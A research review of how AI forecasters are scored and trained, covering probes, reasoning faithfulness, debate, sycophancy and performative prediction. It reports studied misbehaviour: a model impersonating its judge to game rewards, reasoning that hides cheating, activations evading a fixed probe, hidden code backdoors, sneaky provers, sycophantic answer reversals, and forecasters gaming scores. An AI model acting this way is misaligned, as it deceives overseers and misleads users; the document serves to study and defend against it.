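Sarfati and colleagues tested how much of a forecast exists before the reasoning starts. They gave a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning section and made it answer immediately. On 67% of test questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model most often gave after reasoning. Its average confidence on each question was also nearly the same with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90).

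Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The right answer was usually not among the candidates the model had rated likely, which suggests that the model lacked information and more reasoning would not have helped. The questions and articles were fixed in advance, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasters that search for information as they reason.

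The researchers conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins, but a forecast can be predictable in advance and still depend on the reasoning. To test for dependence, a researcher has to change the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes two standard tests, which insert mistakes into the reasoning or replace it with meaningless filler and then check whether the answer changes.

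Yaldiz and colleagues ran a test of this kind by swapping the models' reasoning, and the models changed their answers at least 92% of the time. Those models were classifying text and choosing between fixed options, so forecasting models may behave differently. The two results suggest that a model follows the reasoning it is given but usually writes reasoning that supports the answer it was already likely to give. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) supports the second point, finding that a model's confidence before reasoning influences the reasoning it then writes.

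A reasoning score could improve judgement if it led the model to write arguments that pointed to different conclusions, but it would achieve little if the model only added approved phrases to the same argument. Trainers can also design the system so that its forecasts depend more on the reasoning it writes down. Chai and colleagues' forecaster, for example, works from its own notes, so information it leaves out can't affect later stages unless the forecaster finds that information again.

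### What the probes read

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, at a series of layers. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to estimate from these numbers whether the model's final answer would turn out right. The simplest kind averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens to get a list x, then calculates

b = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + c))),

where b is the estimated probability of being right. Training chooses the weights w and the constant c to maximise the log score on resolved questions, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers' preferred probe also uses information about how activations vary together across the text.

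The researchers used a probe to follow the changes in evidence. Across 1,792 cases from both tests, the sizes of the changes in the probe's estimate and in stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.57. The two moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and 79% of the time in the 107 cases where the forecast changed but the wording did not.

These results show that activations can reveal an influence that the text leaves out. The researchers overstate the finding when they call the probe a lie detector, because it estimates correctness and the model may not have intended to deceive. The gap between 0.57 and 0.22 is also partly an artefact. Only the higher figure includes the false articles, and a change in a number is easier to match with another number than with a measure of wording.

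They also compared the probes' calibration with that of stated confidence, both for Eternis-Forecaster and for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Discrimination, stated | Discrimination, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
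| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

Eternis-Forecaster was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%. The probe corrected most of this overconfidence but was no better than the stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones, so isotonic regression on the stated confidence might have worked as well. The researchers did make this comparison on mathematics, using a model trained with Ma and colleagues' method. The calibration error was 0.125 for the corrected stated confidence and 0.143 for the probe.

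The GLM results are harder to explain as a simple correction, because isotonic regression can't produce such a gain in discrimination. In some attempts, the models' reasoning stated the answer or a probability before the end, which could have helped the probe. Without those attempts, the probe's lead in discrimination was no longer statistically significant for GLM-4.7-Flash but remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air.

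Most of the tests, including all the faithfulness tests, used a single family of small forecasting models made by Eternis. Its partner in the study was Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback and review. Nobody has repeated the tests on the much larger systems that now forecast about as well as skilled people.

### Three explanations for the gap

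If a model states 93% and a probe gives 70%, the model may believe 70% and report something else. Or the probe may have learned from past outcomes that events this model puts at 93% happen about 70% of the time, and so makes a correction that the model itself never makes. The model may also have no single belief, and may use different probabilities when it reports, bets and plans.

People can easily mistake a corrected forecast for the forecaster's private belief. Cara was certain of every rain forecast she made, but someone who saw only a calibrator's corrected versions might think she secretly had doubts.

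Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by offering the model a contract that costs $0.80 and pays $1 if its answer is right, and seeing whether it buys. They could also alter the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model's behavior changes.

| Explanation | Does the model buy at $0.80? | What follows from altering the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| It privately believes 70% | No | Its bets and other decisions change to match |
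| The probe has learned a correction | Yes | Its decisions hardly change |
| It has no single belief | It depends on how the offer is presented | Some decisions change and others don't |

One bet would prove little, since many of the agents in Stair AI's contest placed bets that didn't fit their stated probabilities. The researchers would need to test many kinds of decision and compare the alteration with random ones of the same size, because any large disturbance can change a model's behaviour. According to *Features as Rewards* (2026), a successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but only an intervention that reliably changes behaviour shows that the model uses it.

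An easier check is to train a second classifier on the same outcomes using only the text. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy can be explained without supposing that the model has a private belief. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to act or abstain, found that text alone explained much of what probes had seemed to detect before the reasoning began. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the underlying worry that a probe, which is trained on the right answers, may learn the task from them.

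A learned correction is the simplest explanation for Eternis-Forecaster's better calibration. Probes that read only the prompt already had a discrimination of about 0.76. Every attempt at a question shares the same prompt, so these probes could only have been separating easy questions from hard ones. One strong clue was whether the articles mentioned the right answer. The model was right on at least 86% of questions when they did and on at most 33% when they didn't. A probe could learn to recognise such prompts even if the model never worked out its own chance of being right. This evidence does not establish Sarfati and colleagues' claim that the overconfidence comes more from poor self-report than from poor self-knowledge.

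Their other results give some reason to doubt that the model has a single belief to find. As they increased the randomness of the 8-billion-parameter model's word choices, the share of attempts that gave its most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while its stated confidence stayed near 50%. Liu and colleagues used this kind of agreement between attempts to estimate internal confidence, but it depends heavily on the randomness setting, which the user chooses.

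### Training on what a probe reads

A probe could provide a reward even if it has only learned a correction. Sarfati and colleagues suggest training a model to state the confidence that a probe reads from it. If q is the stated confidence and b is the probe's estimate, the reward could be −(q − b)². The trainer could calculate this without waiting for the question to resolve, and b is a less noisy target than a single outcome. But the model would also learn the probe's mistakes, and nobody would know how large these were on questions unlike those used to fit the probe. The probe's calibration error was 0.140 on a later set of questions based on Al Jazeera's reporting, three times its error on the main test.

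Training can also make a probe unreliable by changing the activations it classifies. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows this in models that comply with harmful requests. The researchers penalised activations that a probe classed as harmful. When they kept the probe fixed, the penalty fell to zero because the activations moved to the safe side of the probe's boundary, but the models still gave harmful answers.

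Refitting the probe after every update worked much better, and harmful answers became far less common. When asked how to make a bomb, one model instead gave a recipe for chicken fajitas that it called a "bomb dish". Many other responses were garbled.

The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest without garbling its answers. On a test that pressures models to contradict beliefs they have stated elsewhere, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. New probes could still distinguish honest responses from dishonest ones almost perfectly. This is evidence against the view, defended by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, that developers should never train on interpretability tools because doing so will leave them unable to check the model. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that toxicity remained detectable after training on preferences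 between responses, but that supervised fine-tuning did not preserve this detectability in the same way.

Applying this to forecasts would be harder. The honesty experiment refitted its probes on examples that researchers had labelled as honest or deliberate lies, but nobody can label a forecaster's private probability. A trainer would instead have to refit the probe on whether answers to old, resolved questions proved right. That would keep the probe accurate about correctness on those questions, which is different from detecting a gap between what the forecaster believes and what it reports.

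### Less reasoning on the page

Reasoning scores and other checks on written reasoning also become less useful as models do more of their work without writing it down. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. In the technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

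The institute measures, among other things, how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without visible working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. If the results for Eternis-Forecaster are typical, forecasting from a few supplied articles may need even less written working.

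Training choices affect whether a model's stated reasoning shows how it made a forecast. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety and urged developers to consider how their decisions might damage it. Rewarding reasoning that looks good is one decision that might do so. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reviews earlier experiments in which models penalised for bad reasoning learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

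The decline can be avoided, though. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains models to keep information about their eventual output in their reasoning, without grading the reasoning for any particular behaviour. This made the models' behaviour easier to predict from what they wrote, even in models that earlier training hadn't damaged. A trainer could add a similar reward to a reasoning score, for arguments that let a reader work out the forecast. The trainer would have to remove any stated probabilities before the reader saw the argument, or the model could earn the reward by writing its number in the first line.

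## How the incentives hold up under adversarial pressure

A model that can write reasoning to support a forecast it has already made could do the same for a forecast it knows is wrong. Training may push a model to earn a good reasoning score for a false conclusion, which tests the scoring rules. Outsiders may also put pressure on an honest forecaster by giving it false evidence or arguing with it until it changes its mind. These two pressures need different defences, because a model can follow every rule of good reasoning and still start from a lie someone told it.

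### Training one copy to lie

Shulman proposed a test of the rules in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Researchers would choose a small set of rules that are associated with accurate answers, then train an AI to follow all of them while trying to get an error or a deception through. He compared this with an experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in code and researchers tested procedures for stopping it, which helped but were not perfect. Shulman hopes such work will eventually produce rules and audits that even a superintelligent AI can satisfy by telling the truth but not while deceiving people. The same rules should stop people from using AI to write convincing propaganda.

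Researchers can run the test by training two copies of a model under the same rules. One copy is rewarded for scoring well while arguing for the truth, and the other for scoring well while arguing for something false. Researchers then compare the best scores the copies can reach. The rules work only if the truthful copy stays ahead as optimisation increases, and a large lead at the start doesn't guarantee that.

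The invented scores below show how true arguments can lose their lead. A judge scores each argument out of 30. True arguments average 20 points with a standard deviation of 2, and false ones average 14 with a standard deviation of 4. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Each copy writes several arguments and submits its best.

| Arguments written | Best true argument | Best false argument | Truth's lead |
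|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 23.1 | 20.2 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 26.5 | 27.0 | −0.5 |

*Invented figures, showing the average best score.*

The best score among n arguments is roughly the average plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln n), so the side whose scores vary more eventually catches up as n grows. A researcher who stopped at ten arguments would miss this and conclude that the rules work. A maximum score causes a similar problem, because the judge can't distinguish between two copies that both earn the maximum of 30.

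Researchers would have to define "false" carefully for forecasts, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time, and a flawless argument for 70% will often look wrong afterwards. The lying copy should argue for a distorted probability, such as 90% when the best available forecast is 60%, and researchers should compare the copies over many questions.

In his Forethought essay on AI for epistemics, Finnveden proposes a test of people as well as rules. A red team, whose job is to attack a system to find its weaknesses, makes an AI's advice as subtly misleading as possible. Human readers then use the advice to forecast events up to a year away. If they don't notice that the advice is misleading and make terrible forecasts, Finnveden would assume that a scheming AI could also mislead people about longer-range questions. He thinks it could probably also mislead them about the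 near future in rare, high-stakes situations that it could recognise.

### What happens when a model trains against a judge

A reasoning score is a proxy for a quality that nobody can measure directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a language model optimises a proxy, using reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores. The large model's score, which represented true quality, rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

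The pattern was regular enough to fit a formula. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. When Gao and colleagues sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest score, true quality followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, quality followed d(α − β ln d), which returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results.

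Simple random noise in the score would not cause such a fall. If half the variation in a bell-shaped score reflected quality and half were independent noise, answers that scored 10 points above the mean would still average 5 points better in quality. A reasoning score could therefore be useful even if its correlation with accuracy were as weak as the 0.19 that Karvetski and colleagues measured. The danger is answers that score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

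*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that have no separate reward model, and the pattern remained after correcting for answer length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the number of human comparisons behind the reward limits how much a trainer can optimise against it.

The judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the kind that would apply written rules. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems. A weaker language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and judged whether the answer was right, and this judgment determined the reward. The team used the true answers only to measure progress.

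Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training. The judge did not change, but its written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

Two attempted fixes made the problem worse. Showing the judge two solutions at once, much as constitutional AI does, led the model to exploit the judge faster. Requiring solutions in numbered steps lowered peak performance and led to a rapid decline.

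Chai and colleagues' rubric for forecasters improved accuracy, but an imperfect score also does that early in training, before accuracy starts to fall. A trainer can detect the decline only by checking forecasts against outcomes, so on questions that never resolve, training could continue long past the peak without anyone noticing. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues ran the two-copy test. Their models weren't assigned a side, so the experiments can't show whether the best honest argument would still have outscored the best dishonest one.

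### Retraining the judge on successful lies

The closest experiment to the two-copy test is in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024). One language model played two roles on school mathematics problems. The *helpful prover* earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the *verifier*, and the *sneaky prover* earned one for incorrect solutions that did. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included those from earlier rounds.

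In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions came to score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, or higher. Retraining restored part of the correct solutions' advantage, since the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to succeed in later rounds. The researchers also attacked the verifiers with provers trained separately to mislead them, using three different rewards. Against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps once the verifier had been trained on one round of misleading solutions. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round.

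Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. This second result counts against using a copy of a model to grade that model's reasoning.

People also benefited, at least when judging honest solutions. Contractors with 45 seconds per problem judged the helpful prover's later solutions more accurately than its early ones. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but that part was a pilot study with design flaws.

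For reasoning scores, the experiment suggests that honest reasoning can again score higher than deceptive reasoning if the scorer is repeatedly retrained on the lies that fooled it. This retraining requires questions with known answers. It also conflicts with Shulman's wish for a small, simple set of rules, because each patch makes the set larger. Deception is also easier in forecasts than in mathematics. A wrong solution to a school math problem contains an error that a careful reader can find, whereas a misleading forecast may contain only true statements with the wrong emphasis.

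A prover trained to write checkable solutions was less accurate than one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) aims to avoid this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form the verifier can check. A sneaky translator's task is to make wrong answers convincing, and it receives the right answer so that it can avoid giving it.

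*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested newer models on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a wrong answer in up to 12 rounds of discussion with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It fooled Haiku in 12 of 198 runs, and in 18 of 198 when its instructions included more strategic advice. These low rates are encouraging, but Sonnet was only prompted to deceive, which corresponds to the top row of the invented table. The rate could be much higher after training.

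### Letting an opponent reply

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and each can point out the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The questions were about science fiction stories that the advisers and debaters could read but the judges could not. A tool marked which quotations were genuine.

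| Judge's accuracy | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. With a single adviser, this helped more when the adviser was arguing for a wrong answer, and judges became less accurate. The researchers suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In debate, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew.

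This is the best evidence on how the advantage of arguing for the truth changes with optimisation, and it counts against the usual reasoning score, which grades one argument by itself. A trainer could instead grade an argument after an opponent has replied to it. But the debate result depended on verified quotations, and without them a debater could have invented a different story. Forecasters may have no equivalent to those quotations, because they often have to argue about which sources to trust.

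Debate also helps people whose initial beliefs are wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate made people more accurate and better calibrated about COVID-19 claims than a single adviser did, even when they held strong prior beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about an unfamiliar technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

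Language models were less reliable judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Panels of identical judges could also shift towards the wrong answer. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who was the only one with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. The judges' starting beliefs came from prompts, which may simply have instilled the wrong beliefs more firmly. Still, developers who want several graders for a reasoning score have a reason to use different models.

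*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) says that debate can succeed only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, the critic has nothing useful to add.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate during training by adding a critic to their mathematics experiment. The critic, which was the same model in another role, received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the result with true answers, and accuracy no longer collapsed later in training. The critic needed a strict word limit, because without one it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time. Instructing the critic to admit when a solution was correct had no lasting effect, because it lost points for doing so. With a weaker judge, the critic learned to invent quotations from the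 solution.

Defending the truth can also be hard. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it made slow progress, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions itself. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuaded judges more often when they defended positions they already favoured, yet comparisons of the arguments tended to rate those against the models' own beliefs as higher in quality. A reasoning score grades quality, so it could reward insincere arguments. The finding concerns the models' beliefs, though, which may differ from the truth.

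### People who take misleading advice

Finnveden's test needs human readers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They told GPT-4.5 to argue for assigned answers to questions about science, logic and probability, and allowed it to make false claims. In their first experiment, 123 students each discussed five questions with the model and learned the correct answer after each one. On the last question, the model always argued against the student's original answer. It persuaded the student 76% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 82% when it argued for a wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance.

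The model's record affected how much students trusted it. After four correct answers in a row, it persuaded students of a false answer in 23 of 24 cases. This supports Finnveden's concern about rare, high-stakes lies, because a long record of honest forecasts would make a single dishonest one more persuasive. After four wrong answers, the model still persuaded students 61% of the time. They noticed that it was often wrong but could not tell whether it was mistaken or deceiving them.

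The final question was always one the student had felt unsure about, which made persuasion easier. In later experiments, truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident. When students did not learn the correct answers, they trusted consistently wrong models as much as consistently right ones. People who take advice about the distant future don't learn the correct answers either.

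GPT-4.5 didn't have to follow any rules of reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether such rules would have protected the students. The experiment does provide a baseline for Finnveden's red team. If the rules work, false answers should be much less persuasive than true ones.

### Why real outcomes are harder to fool

A model can get a higher score from a learned judge by changing what it writes, but this doesn't affect whether most events happen. If a deceptive copy reports 90% when the evidence supports 60%, its expected Brier score gets worse, however persuasive its argument is. If a model's average Brier score improves on enough new questions, and it can't obtain or affect the answers, its forecasts must have become more accurate.

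Rewarding a model based on real outcomes doesn't prevent it from overfitting to its training questions, so a trainer still has to test it on new ones. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much larger when the reward came from true answers than when it came from the judge, and the researchers don't know why.

Rare lies are also hard to detect from average scores. A forecast that is 50 percentage points from the honest probability adds 0.25 to the expected Brier score for that question. If a model lies like this once in 10,000 questions, its average worsens by 0.000025. In Turtel and colleagues' comparison, repeated training runs with the same Brier reward differed by almost 200 times that amount.

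A forecaster can also exploit the way a trainer applies the score. Suppose it is 95% confident in its answers to half the questions and regards the other half as toss-ups. If it answers everything honestly, its expected Brier score is 0.149. If it may skip questions, it can lower this to 0.048 by answering only the easy half, without forecasting any better. If the trainer counts each skipped question as a 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, the forecaster gains nothing by skipping, because an honest forecast never has a worse expected score than that. A model that writes its own questions could fill the set with easy ones, so another system should write or choose them.

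Resolving questions has the same problem as using learned judges, because the resolver is usually a language model and a proper score rewards the forecaster for predicting its verdict. If 10% of announced mergers fall through but the resolver counts every announced merger as completed, the forecaster scores best by giving each one a 100% chance of completion, not 90%. Hiding the forecast from the resolver doesn't correct this error, because the forecaster can still predict it. A forecaster that can publish pages the resolver will read could also plant evidence that its forecasts came true.

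A model can also score well by exploiting leaked outcomes or market prices that a trader can move. All these weaknesses lie in how questions are supplied and resolved, which developers can audit more easily than they can find every argument that fools a judge.

### Hostile prompts and persistent users

Outsiders can attack a forecaster without changing its training. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for small prompt changes that lower a model's stated confidence. One method removes each word in turn to find which ones affect confidence most, then replaces those with synonyms or typos. Another builds a short phrase from words about uncertainty and refines it by trial and error. An attacker who gets this phrase into a model's standing instructions can lower its confidence on every later question.

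The attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30% and, in the worst case, changed every answer that had been correct. Most of the defences the researchers tried were ineffective or made things worse. The experiments mainly used GPT-3.5 and the small Llama-3-8B, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

Users can have a similar effect just by disagreeing. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues (2024) in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked the same question. They changed 15% to 34% when users asserted something false, and OpenAI's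 reasoning model o3 abandoned correct answers in 18% of trials. The two sets of figures come from different models and tests, so the lower ones don't show that models have become less likely to change their answers.

Susceptibility to pressure varies greatly between models. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that user pressure made a Qwen3 model give up 17% of its correct answers and a Llama-3.2 model 74%. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studied five models that handle both images and text. A plain false statement swayed their reasoning more than a claim of authority or an appeal to what other people think. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's reasoning was swayed in 31% of cases and GPT-5.4-Mini's in 79%.

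A model that never changed its mind would be no better. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* also found that models corrected a wrong answer 54% to 64% of the time after seeing genuine evidence. The rate fell by 7 to 15 percentage points when the same information appeared as the user's own claim. Training a model to distrust its users could widen this gap.

Probability theory shows how much a user's objection should change a model's confidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, and its users object to 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. An objection should reduce its confidence to 50%, because the model is as likely to be right and face an objection (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08) as to be wrong and face one (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). If the user then repeats the objection without giving a new reason, the model's confidence should hardly change.

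### Calibration after an argument

A model's calibration on its first answer is a poor guide to its calibration later in the conversation. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B factual questions and then sending it a persuasive message that challenged its answer. The paper measured confidence using the probabilities the model gave to its own words. After the challenge, calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.26 on one set of trivia questions, and by 0.14 and 0.10 on two other datasets. The model became overconfident in its new answers. On average, in 24% of the conversations in which confidence increased, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

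Zhang and colleagues then trained a probe to estimate, at each turn, whether the current answer was right. On the trivia questions, its calibration error was 0.05 before the challenge and 0.02 after it. The probe was trained on similar conversations, so it could learn how often models end up wrong after giving way. The language model did not change and still gave way. The overall Brier score improved only from 0.22 to 0.20, which suggests that the probe corrected the general level of confidence more than it separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also have a separate method for making answers more robust, which uses the probe's estimates to influence which words the model generates.

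Training a model to resist one form of pressure apparently carries over poorly to another. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used GRPO with rewards designed to reduce sycophancy. On an independent test, the trained models were 15 to 17 percentage points less likely to adopt an answer the user had suggested in advance, but only 0 to 4 points less likely to back down when challenged after answering.

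None of these experiments compares a model before and after it is trained with a proper score, so we don't know from them whether forecasting rewards make models harder to sway. We have little reason to expect much protection from training on single questions, because nobody argues with the model before it receives its reward. A trainer could add simulated users who object, sometimes with good evidence and sometimes with none, and score the model's final forecast. A proper score would then favour models that update on good evidence and ignore objections made without evidence.

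### False evidence

Planted news is a more severe form of the same problem. Invented articles usually swayed Eternis-Forecaster, even though it was trained using forecasting outcomes. Sarfati and colleagues did not run the same test on the model it was trained from, so the effect of the training on this susceptibility is unknown.

Outcome training could increase a model's trust in false reports if all the articles used in training are genuine. Suppose that reports of a certain kind prove correct 95% of the time in training, and the model learns to answer 95% when it sees one, which is well calibrated for those articles. If an adversary later plants as many false reports of that kind as there are genuine ones, only 47.5% of them will prove correct. The model's forecasts of 95% would then have an average Brier score of 0.475, nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 it would get by always answering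 50%.

The remedy resembles Kirchner and colleagues' retraining of their verifiers. A trainer could plant false articles among the genuine ones and score the model's forecasts against what happened, which would reward checking sources and comparing accounts. The model would learn to detect the kinds of falsehood in its training data, so an adversary would have a reason to look for other kinds. If false articles appeared in as many as half the training questions, the model might also become too suspicious of ordinary news and give true reports too little weight in its forecasts.

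## Forecasters that can influence what they predict

Scoring forecasts against real outcomes is hard to game only if the forecasts don't affect those outcomes, and some do. A warning of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a report that a bank may fail can start a run on it. Researchers use the term *performative prediction* for a prediction that changes the probability of the event it is about. The proof that a proper score rewards honesty assumes that this never happens. A 1956 paper by John McCarthy, cited in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

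### A false report that earns a better score

Suppose a widely read forecaster reports a probability q for an event, and the event then happens with probability p = 0.2 + 0.5q. Raising the report by ten percentage points makes the event five points more likely. The report matches the resulting probability only if the forecaster says 40%. A report that matches in this way is a *fixed point*, and it is the natural standard of honesty here because readers can rely on it.

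The expected Brier score is still the squared error in the report, (q − p)², plus the unpredictability of the event, p(1 − p), where q is the reported probability and p is the true one. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the error, but one with influence can change both terms.

| Report | Chance of the event | Error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
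| 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 55% | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Putting p = 0.2 + 0.5q into the formula gives 0.2 + 0.1q, so the forecaster does best by reporting 0%, even though the event then happens 20% of the time. The false report adds 0.04 to the expected penalty through its error, but lowers it by 0.08 by making the event easier to predict. The log score would never favor a report of 0%, but it still favors a false one. Its best report is about 18%, and the event then happens about 29% of the time.

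Lowering the probability might be welcome if the event is a bank failure, although anyone who trusted the 0% forecast would be unprepared if the bank failed. But the score doesn't depend on whether the event is good or bad. If the chance were 0.3 + 0.5q, the honest report would be 60%, but the forecaster would score best by reporting 100%, which would raise thechance of the event to 80%.

### How large the distortion can be

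*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no strictly proper score ensures, in general, that the best-scoring forecast is accurate when forecasts can influence events. If events depend smoothly on the forecast and that dependence is drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that still matches the forecaster's beliefs once it has been made.

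The size of the error depends on how strongly the report influences the event. With the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the report q with the best expected score differs from the event's true probability by at most s × |q − ½|, where s is the change in that probability for each unit of change in the report. With s at 0.2 and a fixed point (where the report equals the resulting probability) of 40%, the forecaster reports 37% and the event happens 39% of the time, which hardly matters. If the fixed point is 10% instead, the forecaster reports 0% for an event that happens 8% of the time, which is a serious error if the event is a disaster.

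Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random patterns of influence on questions with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10. For a yes-or-no question, that distance would be an error of about 7 percentage points.

For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the error as small as the trainer likes if the trainer knows how strong the influence can be. But such a rule must punish errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where the penalties are small. No scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for questions with three or more outcomes.

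Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only an estimate of the forecast's error. For example, a trainer could observe two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, under the same published forecast and use the penalty (q − y₁)(q − y₂). Its average is (q − p)², so unpredictability doesn't affect the average penalty and 40% becomes the best report. This could work for hospital patients or traffic, where similar cases recur, but not for an election, which has only one outcome.

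Some events have several fixed points, which are forecasts that prove accurate once people have reacted to them. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Lower scores are better, so 10% and 90% tie for best among these honest forecasts, even though a run is far more likely after a forecast of 90%.

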